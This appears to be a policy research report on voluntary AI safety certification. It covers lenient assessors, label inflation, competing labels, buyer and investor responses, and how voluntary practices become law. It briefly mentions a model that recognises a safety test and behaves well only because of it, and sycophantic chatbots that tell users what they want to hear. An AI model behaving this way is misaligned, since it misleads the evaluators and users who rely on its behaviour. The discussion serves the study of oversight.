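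The AI Safety Index grades most of the leading developers, which leaves few ungraded companies to compare them with. Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks but are not graded, so researchers could check whether they publish whistleblowing policies or measurable thresholds as quickly as the graded companies do. But two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and both still face pressure from customers, governments and other graders.

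The graders could create a better comparison themselves by writing a list of recommendations for each company, publishing a randomly chosen half and keeping the rest sealed for a year. If companies acted on the published recommendations more often than on the sealed ones, publicity would be the likely reason. The public would have to wait a year to learn about some of the weaknesses, so the graders would have to exclude anything urgent from the experiment.

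## Do certificates become easier to earn over time?

A company usually chooses and pays the firm that certifies it. Certifiers therefore have a reason to be lenient, which can make a certificate mean less over time. For example, in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories hired and paid falsely reported that pollution was within legal limits in 29% of cases. Researchers eliminated most of this false reporting by changing how the auditors were hired, paid and checked.

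*Label inflation* means that a certificate keeps its name but comes to require or signify less. The scheme's owner may lower the standard, or assessors may apply an unchanged standard more leniently. Products may also become more dangerous while the standard and the assessors stay equally strict, so that the requirements no longer give enough protection.

Outsiders can detect a lowered standard by comparing the old text with the new, as Zhu did for companies' safety frameworks. Lenient assessment does not show in the text, so somebody has to repeat the assessor's work to detect it. To recognise an outdated standard, outsiders need to know how the risks have changed. ISO/IEC 42001 may already be outdated, because it predates AI agents that break into other companies' systems and does not prescribe stronger controls for more capable models.

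### Shopping for a certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models how the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the owner over the users. The certifier studies the product, sometimes asks for changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more people.

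Developers have more reason to choose a lenient certifier when buyers can't tell it from a tough one. In an invented example, a tough certifier would approve a developer's model with a probability of 40% and a lenient one with a probability of 80%. If buyers can tell the two apart, approval might be worth 10 from the tough certifier and 4 from the lenient one. The developer's expected value is then 4 from the tough certifier and 3.2 from the lenient one, so it chooses the tough one. If buyers can't tell them apart and value either certificate at 7, the expected values are 2.8 and 5.6, so the developer chooses the lenient one. Buyers can't tell from OpenAI's ISO 42001 badge whether the assessor was tough or lenient, because the badge comes without the assessor's name.

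In Lerner and Tirole's model, owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, because users need less persuading. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this prediction in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* and found that better technical standards tended to come from bodies friendlier to the standards' sponsors. The same logic is worrying for AI, because frontier developers have the products that customers most want and so have the least need for a tough certifier's approval.

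In Lerner and Tirole's model, partial regulation reduces welfare when the product is attractive, so the model does not imply that governments should always step in. But their certifiers protect the product's users, whereas a misaligned AI model could also harm people who never chose to use it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. To try to prevent abuse, the court required auditors to be recertified every two years, limited them to three consecutive years with the same plant, and made inaccurate reports grounds for losing certification.

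These safeguards did not work. Auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants, and they randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

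1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

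The researchers also repeated measurements at a sample of the other plants to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors wrongly reported a reading within the legal limit in 29% of those audits, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

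The four changes were made together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. Without those visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

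This is the strongest evidence that assessors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. But the audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity if it didn't submit one. The second team could also measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A voluntary alignment certificate would have neither advantage, because a developer could leave the scheme and no instrument measures alignment.

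### A third credit-rating agency

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Many regulators hoped that such competition would make ratings more accurate.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave ratings closer to AAA, the top grade, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P considered risky were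 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so issuers cannot have caused this simply by dropping the strictest agency. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the value of a good reputation. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and it has less reason to do so if a rival will take some of those profits. Reputation also disciplines agencies slowly, because many bonds fall due ten or 20 years after their first rating. Alignment certifiers might face even slower feedback, since a hidden fault could take years to surface or never surface at all.

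Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this account in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for hidden differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone. The dispute makes the credit rating evidence weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where random assignment rules out this kind of explanation.

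Competition has also had mixed effects in other rating markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share. Regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study which found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered as a second agency.

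Who pays AI auditors may matter more than how many there are. Duflo and colleagues describe research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. More AI auditors would ease the current shortage, but they would not be stricter if developers still hired them.

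### When labels compete

Companies can also choose between labels with different standards. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon model an activist group and an industry association that each offer one label. The activists set their standard to achieve the greatest total improvement, and the association sets its own to maximise the industry's profits. They assume that buyers understand both labels perfectly.

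In one worked example, a firm that improves its product by an amount *s* can charge ln(1 + *s*) for it, while an unimproved product sells for nothing. The improvement costs the firm *θs*, where *θ* is spread evenly across firms from 0.1 to 1.1. A firm joins a label if the price exceeds the cost. If there are two labels, it picks the more profitable one. The last column shows the required improvement multiplied by the share of firms that join.

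| Labels on offer | Improvement required | Share of firms that join | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist label alone | 9.00 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry label alone | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: activist label | 9.00 | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| Both: industry label | 1.53 | 42.3% | 0.65 |

When both labels exist, the industry association's standard falls by 29%. The firms that can improve at the lowest cost prefer the activist label, so the association sets its standard for firms with higher costs. Total improvement is still 1.40, the same as with the activist label alone. In this example, some firms do less because an easier label is available, but this is offset by others that improve for the first time.

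Fischer and Lyon's simulations suggest that a second label helps when only a few firms can improve cheaply, because it attracts firms that would never have met the strict standard. It does harm when most firms have similar costs, because many of them would otherwise have joined the strict label. The industry label became looser in every simulation, while the activist label became stricter in some and looser in others.

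Only a few AI developers have much experience of alignment work, so by this reasoning an easier second label might help at first and then do harm as the methods became cheaper. But the model adds up the improvements of all firms, which makes sense for pollution but much less for a catastrophe that one badly aligned AI system could cause.

The history of forestry labels is more encouraging than the model. Environmental groups started the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and the American forest industry responded a year later with the more flexible Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Environmental groups later called the industry label "greenwashing" in a full-page newspaper advertisement. Yet *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* reports that both labels required more over time. The activist-backed label added more requirements, and they were more likely to cost firms money. Many of the industry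 label's additions may have benefited firms, so adding requirements does not always make a certificate harder to earn.

Results in other industries vary widely. Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024), in *Ratcheting up Private Standards by Exploiting Coopetition*, cite cases in which rival standards pushed each other to improve, settled into separate niches, kept each other from improving, competed to lower their requirements or converged on a middle level. They study the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a certification scheme. In 2009, growers nearly walked out over a proposal to limit planting on forest and peatland. In 2018, the members banned new planting on peatland and adopted strict rules against clearing forest, with little trouble.

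Jespersen and colleagues draw on more than 160 interviews to explain why the palm oil standard became stricter. Critics had damaged the label's reputation, so leading companies competed to look better than it required and developed stricter rules outside the scheme. They still cooperated through the scheme on tools such as methods for defining forest boundaries. Members who had invested in the scheme then brought the stricter rules into its standard. Frontier developers could do something similar if they worked out methods for testing their internal monitors and a certifier adopted them. But this is only one case, and it concerns the standard's requirements rather than their effects. Earlier studies had found that the palm oil certificate had little or no effect on fires, forest loss or orangutan numbers.

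### Europe's energy label

The European Union's energy label originally graded household appliances from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A instead of making an A harder to earn. By the time the EU fixed the outdated label, a refrigerator graded A+ could be among the least efficient on sale, even though the grade still sounded excellent.

In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A-to-G scale for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. It set the requirements so high that almost no products would reach the top class at first. Its 2017 regulation on energy labelling provides for another review when 30% of the units sold reach class A, or 50% reach class A or B. Manufacturers could not switch to an easier label, because the EU's was compulsory.

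An AI certifier should raise its requirements when models gain dangerous abilities or researchers invent better tests, even if few developers meet the existing requirements. A high pass rate is a weaker reason to raise them than it is for refrigerator grades, which no longer help buyers choose when most refrigerators earn an A, because it may mean that the safety test has achieved its purpose. A developer that objected to an increase could leave a voluntary scheme, as the palm oil growers threatened to do, so the certifier might have to announce the rules for future increases before anyone joined.

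### Who may audit an AI developer?

Nobody appears to have repeated the assessments behind a random sample of AI certificates, so we have no AI figure to compare with Gujarat's 29%. Yet the market for AI audits is about to grow, because the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The Accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

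Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord also fails to define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

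Three days later, Patrick Sullivan, an executive at another audit firm, A-LIGN, called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He worries partly that careless auditors will undercut careful ones, as happened in Gujarat, where the usual fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and sells the kind of accredited assessment the article recommends. Strict entry requirements could protect established audit firms from newer competitors, including small research groups that may know more about deceptive models. Desai acknowledges that assessments need both technical evaluators and traditional auditors, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job.

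The interest also shows in Desai's proposals, which would not change who hires and pays the assessor. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Gujarat already had qualified auditors, regular recertification and penalties for false reports, and its audits were still unreliable. The quality reviews are the most promising of these measures, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests rather than just read the assessor's files.

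### Remedies for an alignment certificate

A certifier could copy random assignment by drawing each developer's assessor at random from an approved list. If one of five assessors were lenient, a developer free to choose could hire it every time, while a random draw would select it one time in five. Few organisations can test a frontier model for deception, so the list would be short, and some assessors would have conflicts of interest with particular developers. The main difficulty is that a developer who disliked the draw could leave the scheme. Random assignment would therefore work best if several developers agreed to it together or a large customer insisted on it.

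Pooled fees would stop a developer from rewarding an assessor for a favourable report. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay each assessor an amount fixed in advance and high enough for thorough testing. But if the fund shrank whenever a developer left, the scheme's managers would themselves have a reason to keep developers happy. This pressure would be weaker if developers committed to contributing for several years.

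Charging the people who rely on the certificate might be better still, since they want it to be accurate, but they may be hard to charge. Credit-rating agencies used to charge investors. Becker and Milbourn point out that the agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread and let investors share ratings without paying. A public safety certificate would be even easier to use for free.

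*Accreditation* can exclude assessors who lack the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards. They also want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they too have a stake in the result.

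An accreditor of AI auditors would have to start almost from nothing. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) points out that a state law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. If the accreditor sets a high standard, there may be too few auditors for the work, but if it sets a low one to fill the gap quickly, the auditors' own credential will overstate their competence.

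*Re-inspection* would address this weakness by checking the work as well as the credentials. Gujarat's 20% rate would need adapting because there are so few frontier developers. With six audits a year, checking one in five would mean about one check a year, and an assessor with a single client could go unchecked for years. A second team could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. If the first assessor had falsified ten results, the second team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests.

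The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available so that a second team could repeat the test. But a repeat test would catch only a careless or dishonest assessor. If the model recognised the test both times and behaved well because of it, both teams would reach the same wrong conclusion. The second team would have a better chance of catching this if it designed its own tests.

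If certificates expired with each major model, developers couldn't use an old certificate to sell a new system. The scheme would need its own definition of a major model, perhaps based on abilities or the amount of training. Otherwise, developers could avoid reassessment by calling a large change a minor update. Frequent renewals would also give developers more chances to switch assessors, which could make assessments more lenient unless the scheme controlled the choice of assessor.

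## Do buyers and investors reward safer developers, or does the market split?

A developer that dislikes a certifier's terms can sell without a certificate if enough customers don't mind. In most experiments, people say they trust labelled AI systems more and would rather use them. There is much less evidence from real markets that anyone spends money because of safety itself, rather than performance, price or privacy. A few developers join almost every voluntary scheme, a few join none, and the rest join only some.

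### How a split arises

Suppose an AI market has 100 customers. Twenty-five of them, perhaps hospitals and banks, would each pay $10 a month extra for a certified model. The other 75 mainly want a cheap or powerful model and would pay only $1 extra. The stronger practices and the audit cost a developer $200 a month in total, and this cost is fixed because testing a model for deception doesn't cost more when more people use it.

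A developer that certifies can earn an extra $250 from the 25 careful customers, so certifying is profitable. A rival that serves the other 75 customers could earn only an extra $75 from them by certifying, so it doesn't certify. If it certified to win over the careful customers, competition would drive down the price they pay. The market stays split because neither company has a reason to change.

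With only 15 careful customers, the extra income would be $150 and neither developer would certify. If certification cost less than $75, both could afford it. The market is therefore most likely to split when there are enough careful customers to support one certified developer but too few to make certification worthwhile for the others.

A market split between certified and uncertified products does little harm when the buyer bears the risk. For example, a travel agency that knowingly chooses an uncertified chatbot saves money and accepts that the chatbot may embarrass it.

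Buying from a safer developer offers less protection when a model can harm people who never chose it. Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If one certifies and cuts its own chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one disaster falls from nearly 4% to about 2.2%. Even if that developer eliminated its own risk, the total would still be 2%. Its customers have paid for safety but are still exposed to the other developer's model. The total risk could even rise if certification slowed the safer developer's releases and its customers moved to the rival.

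### What people say about labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how ordinary users respond to AI certificates. It draws on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 Swiss residents about the Digital Trust Label, an existing mark with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The label made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. But the interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about data more readily than worries about how well the AI works, which is what an alignment certificate would mostly cover.

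Later experiments examined what happens to products without a label, which matters more to whether the market splits. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all in the UK, each rated two fictional AI systems. One group saw a label on one of the two systems, and the other group saw no labels. The label raised the average intention to use the labelled system from 3.40 to 4.04 and lowered it for the unlabelled system from 3.32 to 3.03. If real buyers behave like this, developers without a certificate would lose customers to certified competitors and so have a reason to get certified.

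In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Participants said they would pay more for products with better grades, but they rated products with no label about the same as products with the middle grade. A developer that expected a red grade would therefore do better to avoid grading, so the worst developers would stay outside the scheme.

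The wording may explain the difference. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system "has not received a certification label", but companies rarely advertise that they lack one. A certification scheme would put pressure on uncertified developers only if buyers noticed the missing label, perhaps because a public register listed those developers too.

A bad grade may not put buyers off much. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* tested security labels for internet-connected devices. When asked whether the worst grade, a G, would protect them from threats such as hacking, people who saw it gave an average rating of 4.11 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. The presence of a label may have reassured some of them.

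Not every experiment found that labels work. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (*Formal verification for robo-advisors*, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. People whose automated adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, invested an average of €54,454. Those who knew nothing about its quality invested €51,673, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust did not rise either, even when participants read that mathematicians could prove the adviser worked correctly. Their trust depended far more on whether the imaginary investment then made or lost money.

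In this study, the description of the TÜV certificate included a warning that it did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. De Almeida and colleagues instead told people that the label meant the system met the criteria "to be considered trustworthy". The two studies differ in other ways, so the warning may not explain their different results. But any truthful alignment certificate would need a similar warning, and such a certificate may persuade fewer buyers than a label that promises too much.

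### Safety against performance and price

In most label experiments, people can choose the certified product without giving anything up. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to weigh certification against other attractive features by choosing between pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash.

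| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 points |
| The US drug regulator has approved the AI | 11.1 points |
| The Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group, has certified it | 11.1 points |
| The local hospital has certified it | 7.8 points |

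Patients valued approval from a respected private certifier as much as government approval, which is encouraging for voluntary schemes. But raising the AI's performance from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, slightly more than either national mark, so a developer with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on capability. All the visits cost the same, so we can't tell from the study what patients would pay for certification.

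*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested Akerlof's argument about hidden quality in a simulated market. Participants could hand each decision in three kinds of task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. In Akerlof's argument, buyers leave a market with many bad products, but many participants stayed and relied on poor systems.

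Showing people each system's accuracy, but not how well it would generalise, helped them avoid bad systems. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Yet even people with full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned around 20% less than they could have. A certificate could therefore help buyers choose between systems without making them want AI more. The experiment tested accuracy, which benefits the person choosing, so it is weaker evidence that buyers would respond to a certificate that mainly protects other people.

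### What users actually choose

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But trust did not decide which assistant led the market, since Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

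Claude did much better in programming, where it was the first choice for 33% of people who used AI for it. This looks more like a reward for capability than for caution. Claude's users were slightly more likely than ChatGPT's to have a paid plan (34% against 32%), but the survey does not show that they were paying for safety. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

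Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. They valued a promise that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46, and a promise not to train models on their conversations at $2.97. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices, more than any other feature. The plans did not differ in how carefully the developer had tested its model, so these figures don't measure what people would pay for alignment.

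In the survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. People who did know used more tools to protect themselves, which suggests that clear information could change behaviour. But privacy is an easier case than alignment because the person who pays for it gets the benefit.

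The clearest real-world example came in late February 2026, when Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that would have removed its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within days, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Downloads measure behaviour, which survey answers do not, but downloading a free app costs nothing. Many people may have admired Anthropic's stand or wanted to protest against OpenAI, which had just made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Neither motive has much to do with whether Claude pursues its intended goals. Zou's survey took place about four months later and has no earlier figures for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the new users stayed.

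Users can also reward worse alignment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear, improves satisfaction scores while making the chatbot less reliable. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Warnings about the sycophancy reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of returning by less than a fifth of a standard deviation each, and did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A developer that removed the sycophancy might therefore lose some customers to one that kept it, even if both chatbots were accurately labeled.

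### Business and government buyers

Large customers can refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, as well as pay a premium to certified ones. Microsoft, for example, requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI systems it considers sensitive. A supplier without the certificate loses the whole contract, so it has a strong reason to get certified but no reason to do more than the standard requires.

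American federal agencies have long required the cloud services they use to pass a security review called FedRAMP. In December 2025 the White House budget office added conditions on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. Meeting both requirements shows that a developer can protect government data and satisfy a rule about political bias, but not that it can detect a deceptive model.

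A powerful customer can punish a developer for limiting how its models are used. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep suppliers out of military work, and Anthropic went to court. The refusal attracted consumers but lost Anthropic a government customer. The dispute concerned permitted uses rather than alignment, but other developers could learn from it that a public commitment can hurt their business when a large buyer objects.

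Companies also have reasons other than safety for choosing an AI supplier. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provided 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, although only 4% of users made it their main assistant. Many organisations already buy Microsoft's office software, and adding Copilot may be easier than comparing developers' safety records.

People who build with AI models may feel less need for a label than the public does. Many of the AI practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing labels, but one said that trust was not a problem for someone who decides which model to use. Such a person could still misjudge the model, especially in ways that the tests available to customers don't reveal.

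### Insurers

Insurers have a more direct interest in safety than most buyers, because they pay when something goes wrong. The AIUC-1 scheme for AI agents uses this interest by making insurance available to companies that pass. Such a certificate could be valuable even to a firm whose customers ignore it, particularly if ordinary policies stop covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

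The link between certification and insurance could still produce a split. Firms that expect large claims would buy cover and accept its conditions, while a company with few assets might go without insurance and avoid those conditions. The effect on frontier developers is indirect, since the firms that hold AIUC-1 certificates mostly build products on other companies' models. They might ask those companies for better evidence if insurers charged them more for using a risky model. To check whether this happens, researchers would need quotes for the same product built on different models, which insurers don't appear to publish.

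### Investors

Investors could reward a safer developer long before its customers do, by funding it on better terms. In a survey of 56 venture capitalists conducted between September 2025 and February 2026, 73% linked responsible-AI practices to financial success. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 83% (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*).

Investors can believe this without investing accordingly. The 14% who rated their firm's assessment of AI risks as good, a figure that UK Private Capital (2026) also reports, were only about eight people. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the people who ran the survey call the gap "surprising and concerning". An investor who wants to back the safer of two developers but can't tell which is safer will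 probably choose based on growth.

The sample is small, and respondents may care more about the subject than most investors do because the organisations that ran the survey promote responsible investment. Their enthusiasm may also benefit companies other than safer developers, since more than 90% saw major opportunities in infrastructure for responsible AI, such as tools for assurance and governance. A fund could invest in a firm that audits AI models and also in a careless developer.

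The institutions that invest in venture funds take a longer view. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that three out of four of those interviewed recognised significant long-term investment risks in the harm that data and AI do to others. A pension fund with holdings across the economy has reason to care about such harm, because a disaster at one company could damage its other investments. None of these surveys recorded whether anyone had turned down a deal.

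A developer's high share price can't show whether investors think the company is safe or just expect it to be very profitable. Better evidence would be how the price moves after news that changes only investors' view of the developer's safety, such as an unexpected audit result on a day with no other announcements.

### Which developers sign up

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a clearer test of whether developers have split, because companies from any country can sign it. The Code, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most powerful models. Signing helps a company's reputation, and the company can also use the Code to show that it complies with European law.

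The table compares the first list of signatories, from August 2025, with two other voluntary schemes.

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | All chapters | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | All chapters | Signed |
| Google | Signed | All chapters | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | All chapters | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | All chapters | Did not sign |
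| Mistral AI | Signed | All chapters | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed | Safety and security only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | None | Signed |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Signed | None | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed everything, and they had the three highest grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed nothing and had poor grades. These five companies seem to fit a split between careful and careless developers, but the companies in between do not. Mistral signed every chapter of the Code and had the lowest score of all. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, also got an F.

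The companies also stayed out partly for reasons other than safety. xAI supported the Code's safety chapter but said that other parts, including the copyright rules, would harm innovation. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law behind it. A company can object to copyright rules and still test its models carefully, so a missing signature is weak evidence about alignment.

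Developers known mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less likely to sign the Code. Of Mistral, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, only Mistral signed. This may be because a developer has little control over a model after publishing its weights, which makes promises about later monitoring hard to keep. But nationality explains the pattern about as well as openness does. Three of the four that didn't sign are Chinese companies, which answer to a different government and may have less to gain from European approval. Mistral is French, and the Code covers its home market.

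### Is the division widening?

Of the nine companies in the July index, seven signed the Seoul commitments, five signed at least part of the EU Code, and five signed the Accord. These agreements differ too much for the lower counts to show a steady retreat. The Seoul text was a short pledge and the Code is a detailed document tied to a law, so some companies could accept one and not the other. The Accord is an agreement with the American president, and all its signatories are American. Meta refused the Code but signed the Accord a year later, so it had not permanently rejected voluntary schemes.

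The grades give slightly more support to the idea that the gap is widening. The three leaders averaged about 1.3 points more than the other five companies in December 2025, and about 1.5 points more in July 2026. The gap grew because the other companies' average fell, even though Meta's score rose. The leaders did not improve. Two editions with slightly different panels of graders are not enough to establish a trend.

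The same customer may use both careful and careless developers. Zou found that about 43% of users deliberately took different tasks to different assistants. Users would also pay $15.24 a month to keep human reviewers out of highly sensitive conversations, compared with $9.45 for ordinary ones. The same person might therefore pay for a certified assistant to discuss an illness and use an uncertified one to write software. That would be sensible for the user, but an AI agent that writes and runs code is more likely to harm other people than a chatbot that answers medical questions.

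## Do voluntary safety practices become law, or delay it?

Governments can require careless developers to adopt the practices of careful ones, as California has done with safety frameworks. But the laws passed so far mostly require what leading companies already did, and lawmakers dropped several stricter proposals that companies opposed. Voluntary practices may therefore have made moderate laws easier to pass and stricter ones harder.

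### From company policy into statute

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts on frontier AI: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. In all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks, reduce those risks and publish the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The texts are less consistent about other practices.

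| Practice | Voluntary form | Legal form by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Company policies from 2023, then the Seoul commitments | Required by laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The 2023 White House commitments and company frameworks | Required by the EU AI Act; state laws require risk assessments |
| Reporting serious incidents | Rare in company commitments | Required by the EU and all three states |
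| Outside audits | Occasional, on terms the developer accepts | Required in Illinois, optional in California and New York |

CSIS concludes that the bills closest to industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, the clearest failure, would have required developers to test their most powerful models, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Both chambers passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement.

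Compulsory audits nearly disappeared in the same way. New York legislators removed them after fierce opposition. California legislators added them to a later bill, SB 53, in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

The laws may resemble existing practice because lawmakers copied what companies had shown to be feasible, or because companies resisted anything they were not already doing. The resemblance alone doesn't show which mattered more. But incident reporting and the Illinois audits both went beyond what most companies had promised, so voluntary practice did not strictly limit what the law could require.

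### Three legal regimes

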